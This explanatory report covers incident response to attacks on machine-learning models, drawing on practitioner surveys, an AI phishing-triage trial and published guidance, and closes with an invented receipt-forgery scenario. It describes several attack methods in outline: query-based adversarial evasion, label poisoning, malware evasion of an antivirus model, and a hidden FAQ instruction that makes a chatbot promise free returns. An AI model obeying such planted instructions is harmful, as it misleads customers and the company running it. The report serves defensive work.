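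Raff and colleagues suggest making access harder instead, for example by requiring a credit card or a cryptographic key. They also recommend checking whether customers' behaviour fits what the company knows about them. For example, a customer who appears to live in France but translates between many pairs of other languages might be worth checking. Blocking IP addresses also restricts access, though it is not among their suggestions.

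Raff and colleagues describe a case in which criminals in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to fool a tax office's face recognition system, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. The researchers recommend registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key, so that a fake face would be useless without the key even if it fooled the model.

They predicted model extraction less accurately, calling it unrealistic because an attacker could more easily build a model than steal one. The companies accused of it in 2026 were already building their own models and, if the accusations are right, also copied from others.

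Restricting access does little against adversarial examples prepared offline. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with incomplete knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time. They suggest retraining the model regularly so that prepared attacks stop working. But that success rate may be enough for an attacker who loses nothing by failing.

A ban also can't remove poisoned data that a model has already learned from. Raff and colleagues propose digitally signing each training example and its label, which would reveal any later change, and returning to an older version if something goes wrong. This protects data that were correct when signed, but it wouldn't have helped with the false reports to Gmail, where the attackers were the users who supplied the labels.

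Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer can no longer block their use of it by IP address or account. Raff and colleagues discuss an antivirus product that let people work out which pieces of text made a file look harmless, so an attacker could add that text to malware. They accept that a robust model was one of the few workable defences in this case. They also recommend considering robust models for governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other firms' products.

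Their argument is therefore strongest for a service whose owner controls who can use it and can tolerate a few successful attacks. Many commercial AI services meet the first condition, but whether they meet the second depends on how much harm one successful attack can do.

### Scope and duration

Programs already do much of the blocking. They can match millions of requests against a list, remove a block after an hour and restore it if the abuse resumes. They can also recognise many shared addresses. Cloudflare's classifier distinguished carrier-grade NAT, proxies and ordinary addresses with 98% accuracy in tests. A company could use such a classifier to ban individual accounts behind a NAT address, sparing its other users, and to block single-subscriber addresses outright. Cloudflare's classifier mostly erred by mistaking proxies for carrier-grade NAT, so an attacker using a proxy might sometimes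 lose only an account and keep access to the address.

A wider block needs more care because a mistake affects more people. If each of 256 addresses in a range serves 100 people, blocking the whole range shuts out 25,600 people. A human responder may know that the range belongs to a mobile provider in a country where the company has many customers, or may be able to call the provider and ask. The responder can also delay a block that would spoil an investigation. No study described here compares how well people and programs make these decisions, and a hurried administrator can block too large a range.

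Ramanathan and colleagues point out that operators often don't notice when they block too many people, because they have no way to measure it. Neither a person nor a program will learn much from complaints, since someone who can't load a website can't use its complaint form. A company could learn more by letting through a small random share of the requests it would otherwise block, monitoring them closely, and checking how many came from ordinary customers.

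Google's action against NetNut combined human decisions with automatic enforcement. Investigators identified the network's software and coordinated with the FBI and other companies. Android's built-in protection then warned users and disabled apps containing that software.

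## Surveys, interviews and exercises with the people who respond

In most large companies, alarms go first to a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches the company's networks and machines. SOC analysts know about break-ins, stolen passwords and malware. The engineers who built a model know how it normally behaves, but may never have investigated an attack. Responding to an attack on a model can take both kinds of knowledge, and few people have both.

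### What practitioners know about attacks on models

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed the people responsible for building models and for security at 28 organisations. Of the 25 that answered the question properly, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their models. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on models. One security analyst, more worried about phishing and ordinary malware, said such attacks looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that the popular machine learning libraries already protected them.

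Kumar and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, also wrote that a responder would find it hard to tell which other systems depended on a compromised model. Nobody had settled whether to collect the model file, the queries, the training data or all of them as evidence. A company also can't easily suspend a model that runs on its customers' own devices, as Microsoft could with Tay. Most of the 28 organisations were in security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care, so others may have been even less prepared.

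Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. About 82% reported knowing about machine learning and 35% about security, but only 17% knew about both and about attacks on models. Twenty-four had seen somebody get around one of their AI systems. When asked for details, only five described an attack on machine learning, and two of those five doubted that it was intentional. In one of the clearer cases, workers who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and sabotaged the labels. Another participant had seen what looked like poisoning, but the cause was a badly configured filter that had let one family of malware dominate the training data.

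Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) later surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* and asked them to rate from 1 to 100 how likely people were to notice an attack. The answers averaged 50, with a quarter below about 25 and a quarter above about 75. Random guessing would produce the same figures, and the researchers left the question out of their analysis.

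The survey was more informative about how much access attackers have. About 16% of participants limited outsiders to fewer than 100 queries to their model, and about the same share set no limit. Someone searching for an adversarial example would need several accounts to get around the low limit, but a company with no limit has to detect the search. About 36% needed results in real time, which leaves no time for a person to check a doubtful input before the model answers.

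### Readiness in 2026

ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* discusses a 2026 poll by ISACA, an association of IT audit and security professionals. The poll had over 3,400 respondents, according to BriefGlance's *AI Security Lags*. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system and tested it regularly, and 56% did not know how long it would take to halt a system during a security incident.

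Some respondents who didn't know may have colleagues who do, so the poll doesn't show that 56% of organisations would be slow. It also covers every kind of AI, including chatbots that employees use for writing, and a company can be badly prepared for problems with those but well prepared to defend a model it sells.

TechTarget's *The incident response mistake 73% of leaders make* reports a 2026 survey of 600 senior security decision-makers by Sygnia, a company that responds to incidents for clients. Almost all their organisations (99%) had a formal response plan, but 73% of the leaders would not have been fully ready to use it in a major attack the next day. The main thing they lacked was a prior decision about who could authorise what. CIO Influence reports another vendor's survey, in which only a third of respondents felt fully prepared to investigate an incident involving AI. Both vendors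 benefit if companies feel unprepared, though Sygnia's finding about authority is consistent with ISACA's about untested shutdowns.

### False alarms and fatigue

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 SOC staff and interviewed 21 in seven SOCs. Fourteen of the 20 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms. The interviews showed that most of these alarms were "benign triggers", in which the tool had correctly detected something that the organisation had a legitimate reason for. For example, a tool may flag an outdated program that a company keeps because an old system needs it.

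This distinction matters for attacks on models. A detector that flags thousands of similar requests from an insurer testing its new app has detected a real pattern. A detector that was better at finding similar requests would still raise the alarm, and the analyst would still need to know why the insurer is sending them. Alahmadi and colleagues found that alarms often lacked this context and gave no explanation. They also report that checking such alarms can exhaust analysts and eventually make them stop reacting. Some SOCs add to the pressure by judging analysts on how many cases they close.

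A SOC can receive more alerts than any team could read. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115 million network alerts over four years, or about 79,000 a day, from the SOC that protects a US supercomputing centre with more than 17,000 users. According to Yang (2024), who presented the study, the centre recorded 227 real attacks over 20 years, about one a month. The share of alerts that were real can't be calculated from these figures, because one attack can set off many alerts.

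Experiments on the effect of false alarms use much easier conditions. *Cry Wolf* (2020) describes one in which 51 people each judged 50 alerts. In one group 50% of the alerts were false, and in the other 86% were. Even in the second group, about one alert in seven was a real attack, so the experiment can't reproduce the boredom of a queue in which real attacks are very rare.

Analysts can also be right without being able to say why. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 SOC employees real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83% of the alarms correctly but rarely gave a correct reason. The sample is small and comes from one SOC, but if the result holds elsewhere, it is a problem for any response that affects other people, because a customer who loses an account or a judge who has to approve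 a seizure will ask for the reason.

### Analysts with AI assistance

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) measured how an AI agent's help affects analysts sorting suspicious emails. Bono works at Microsoft, which makes the agent. In the trial, 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. One group worked without the agent. A second group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and the emails it had classified as malicious came first in their queue. A third group got the emails in the same order but didn't know about the agent.

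The agent made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono added mistakes. For instance, he labeled a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 "not malicious" and attached the explanation the agent had written for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. The table shows how often analysts made the same mistake as the agent.

| Agent's mistake | Analysts who saw the verdict | Analysts without the agent |
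|---|---|---|
| Called a malicious email safe | 46% | 17% |
| Called a safe email malicious | 54% | 48% |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. The agent's reassurance made analysts much more likely to miss an attack, but its accusations had little measurable effect.

Analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute if the agent closed every email it considered safe and they checked only the rest. That figure assumes the agent makes no mistakes. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails, they found 3.1 times as many per minute.

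Bono concludes that people should not review the emails the agent calls safe, because they usually agree with it. But when the agent wrongly called attacks safe, analysts who saw the verdict still caught 54% of them, and analysts without the agent caught 83%. A company could keep most of the time savings and have analysts check a random sample of closed emails without seeing the verdict.

Phishing emails are inputs designed to deceive people, and analysts working without an agent missed about a fifth of those in the trial. They also called about 35% of the safe emails malicious, a far higher false positive rate than Anthropic reports for its filters. The comparison is unfair to the analysts, because every email had already seemed suspicious to someone, and analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email but only one for recognising a safe one. The trial did not test the tiny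 pixel changes that fool image models, which might not fool a person.

More explanation doesn't necessarily prevent over-reliance, which is when people follow a computer's wrong advice. *From Text to Trust* (2025) describes an experiment in which people predicted incomes and repeat offences with advice from an AI model. Adding a language model's written analysis didn't significantly change their accuracy or how often they followed wrong advice.

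A language model could also judge alarms without an analyst. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) judged 98% of the alarms correctly in one collection and 97.1% in another. The second figure overstates how well it detected attacks, because only five of that collection's 35 alarms were real attacks and GPT-5 missed one of them.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a less favourable result. A language model closed about 90% of the false alarms, reducing them from about 33 a day to 3. But it also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alarms that contained evidence of an attack. This lowered the share of all attacks for which analysts would have received an alarm from 53% to between 30% and 37%.

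The use of AI in security is growing fast. Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* reports a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company, in which 78% of practitioners said they actively used AI in security, up from 50% a year earlier. Two thirds said AI guidance had misled them at least once in the past year, but this figure doesn't distinguish people misled once from those misled every week.

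### Exercises and guidance

Several organisations have published guidance on responding to AI incidents. The guidance is based on the judgement of experienced people rather than measured results, so it isn't evidence that following it helps companies stop attacks sooner. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes current practice as fragmented and sometimes improvised, and calls for response plans tested in real operations.

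Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, gives the advice of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies. She reports that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. That count leaves out unnoticed attacks, but it still gives responders a good reason to consider an ordinary fault first. Finding the cause can take weeks, so Brennen recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before launch for what to do with the system in the meantime. She also wants companies to decide in advance who is in charge, how to reproduce an incident, and when to watch an attacker instead of stopping them.

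In-Q-Tel practises such decisions in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented incident without touching real systems. In the scenario for one 60-minute session, a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detector just as officials need it to judge a politically sensitive video. Participants can discover that nobody knows who may switch the detector off, but the exercise can't measure how long they would take to find an attacker in real logs.

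The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) focuses on whether responders can see what a system is doing and whether they can control it. A team that can stop the system but can't see which part failed will probably shut down too much. In one of the institute's invented examples, someone hides an instruction in a company's FAQ, and its chatbot starts telling customers that all returns are free. The company has to suspend the whole service unless it has records that let it isolate the altered FAQ entries and keep the chatbot running. The institute states that its document is not a list of best practices.

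The Coalition for Secure AI (2025), an industry group, offers more detailed instructions. It advises companies to log prompts, the tools an AI agent uses and changes to the agent's memory. Its playbooks use a standard format for automated security procedures. The five it lists cover poisoned training data, three kinds of manipulation through prompts, memory or documents, and theft of cloud credentials. None covers model extraction or evasion by repeated queries.

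Microsoft has published an account of which practices from ordinary incident response carry over to machine learning systems. One person, not necessarily the best technical expert, should be in command. Responders should stop the harm before they look for the cause, and nobody should get into trouble for raising an alarm too early. But because a model's answers vary, a single successful test doesn't prove that a repair works. Privacy rules that limit what a company records can also leave investigators with little evidence.

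Microsoft divides its response into three stages. In the first hour, responders block known harmful inputs and restrict access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for related cases, mostly with automated tools. Then they repair the model, however long it takes. Microsoft considers lists of blocked inputs useful at first but a losing strategy in the long run because attackers adapt. It also recommends scheduled breaks and proper handovers, since responders may spend days looking at AI-generated violent or sexual material.

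### An invented attack on a receipt checker

The following incident and its figures are invented. A company runs a classifier that tells insurers whether a photographed receipt is forged. A forger starts sending altered versions of a single receipt to find one that the classifier accepts. The forger sends 20 requests a minute from 12 accounts.

At 9:00, after 600 requests, a stateful detector flags the account that has sent the most. A program immediately limits requests that resemble the flagged receipt to one a minute across all accounts. By 10:00, the forger has received 60 more answers. Without the limit, the forger would have received 1,200 more, which exceeds what recent evasion methods typically need for a whole attack.

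The flagged account belongs to an insurer that has been a customer for three years. The insurer may be testing a new app, or the model may be drifting, meaning its answers are getting worse because the receipts people send have changed. An engineer finds that other customers' receipts are getting the usual mix of answers, so drift is unlikely. The analyst on duty phones the insurer and learns that nobody there is running a test; somebody has stolen the insurer's key.

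The analyst then searches for other accounts that have sent a similar receipt and finds 12 more, 11 of them less than a week old. The twelfth belongs to another insurer, which sent the receipt only once, the day before. In a second phone call, the analyst learns that a customer had submitted the receipt with a claim. If a program had banned every account on the list, it would have shut out an innocent insurer. The company might also have missed the name and bank details on the claim.

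The incident commander, who is in charge of the response, must now decide whether to watch the forger or stop them. Anthropic sometimes delays a ban to identify the operator of a proxy network first. Here, one accepted forgery could be worth thousands of dollars, so the commander acts at once. The hostile accounts use nine IP addresses. Eight of them have not been used by any other customer in the past month, and the commander blocks those for two hours. The ninth is a carrier-grade NAT address that 40 other customers share, so the commander leaves it open. The commander also closes the 11 new accounts, and revokes the stolen key once the insurer has installed a new one.

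The company normally deletes receipts after two days to protect privacy. Its privacy officer agrees to keep the forger's images, along with the model's answers, the version of the model, and the account and address records. The exception does not cover other customers' receipts.

At 10:30, the analyst finds that the classifier accepted two of the altered receipts. Blocking the accounts won't stop these, because the forger can now submit them to an insurer in an ordinary claim. The company could roll back to last month's model, but nobody has found signs of poisoning, and images that fool one model often fool a similar one. Shutting down the service would leave insurers to check 30,000 receipts a day by hand. Instead, the product owner sends only receipts from the same chain of shops to the insurers' staff and stops giving confidence scores. The commander warns insurers about the two accepted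 receipts.

Over the next week, the engineer retrains the model with the forger's images labelled as forgeries. Before launch, the engineer tests the new model on the receipts the company has set aside for this and on new alterations, since the forger could easily make more. The company then watches the model's results for two weeks.

| Step | Who decides | Skill needed | What a program could do |
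|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm | Analyst on duty | Telling an attack from a fault in the detector | Slow similar requests |
| Drift, heavy user or attack | Analyst and engineer | Knowing how the model and the customer normally behave | Compare answers across customers |
| Linking accounts | Analyst | Weighing weak evidence; questioning customers | List accounts with similar images, addresses or payments |
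| IP block | Incident commander | Estimating who else uses an address | Detect shared addresses; lift the block on time |
| Key revocation | Incident commander | Telling the owner from the thief | Cancel the old key and issue a new one |
| Preserving logs | Privacy officer | Knowing the rules on evidence and privacy | Suspend deletion at the first alarm |
| Rollback or shutdown | Product owner | Weighing fraud against disruption | Switch to an older model or to manual checks |
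| Repair | Engineer | Retraining and testing models | Retrain; run the standard tests |

Only checking for drift, deciding whether to roll back and making the repair require much knowledge of machine learning. The rest is ordinary security work if the company has recorded the queries and the responders know whom to call.

### Speed and judgement

If the forger had sent 20 requests a second instead of 20 a minute, the first 1,000 would have taken 50 seconds. No analyst could have opened the alarm, understood it and acted in that time. Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), based on a survey of 1,253 people, describes the same problem with AI agents, which finish changing records and accounts before anybody reviews the changes. Microsoft warns that a gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a person sees the first one.

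This is a convincing argument for letting a program take the first step, but a much weaker one for letting it take the later ones. Slowing similar requests would have caused little harm even if the alarm had been false, and the company could undo it in a second. It also gave the analyst an hour to find out who was behind the accounts. The decisions about the stolen key and the second insurer depended on facts that were not in the logs, and a mistake would have cut off an honest customer.

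In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 18 of 20 SOC staff agreed that automated systems cannot detect and assess possible attacks alone, but they were also judging the value of their own jobs. The language model that closed up to half of the alarms showing an attack is better evidence for their view, although other systems may do better. However, unaided analysts in Bono's trial called a third of safe emails malicious. None of these studies tested how well people judge an attacker's intentions or the harm to bystanders, the judgements that supporters of human control consider most important.

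A person who only approves a program's decisions may add little. Analysts in Bono's trial missed far more attacks after the agent had labeled an email safe, and someone who must approve hundreds of bans a day is unlikely to examine each one closely. Reviewers would be more useful if they handled only the few actions that affect many people, and formed their own opinion before seeing the program's decision.

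A company can also miss out on both the speed of automation and the judgement of human responders. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the theft of customers' credit card data from Target, a US retailer, in 2013. Target's new detection system recognised the malware, and staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to the SOC in Minneapolis, which ignored it. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off.
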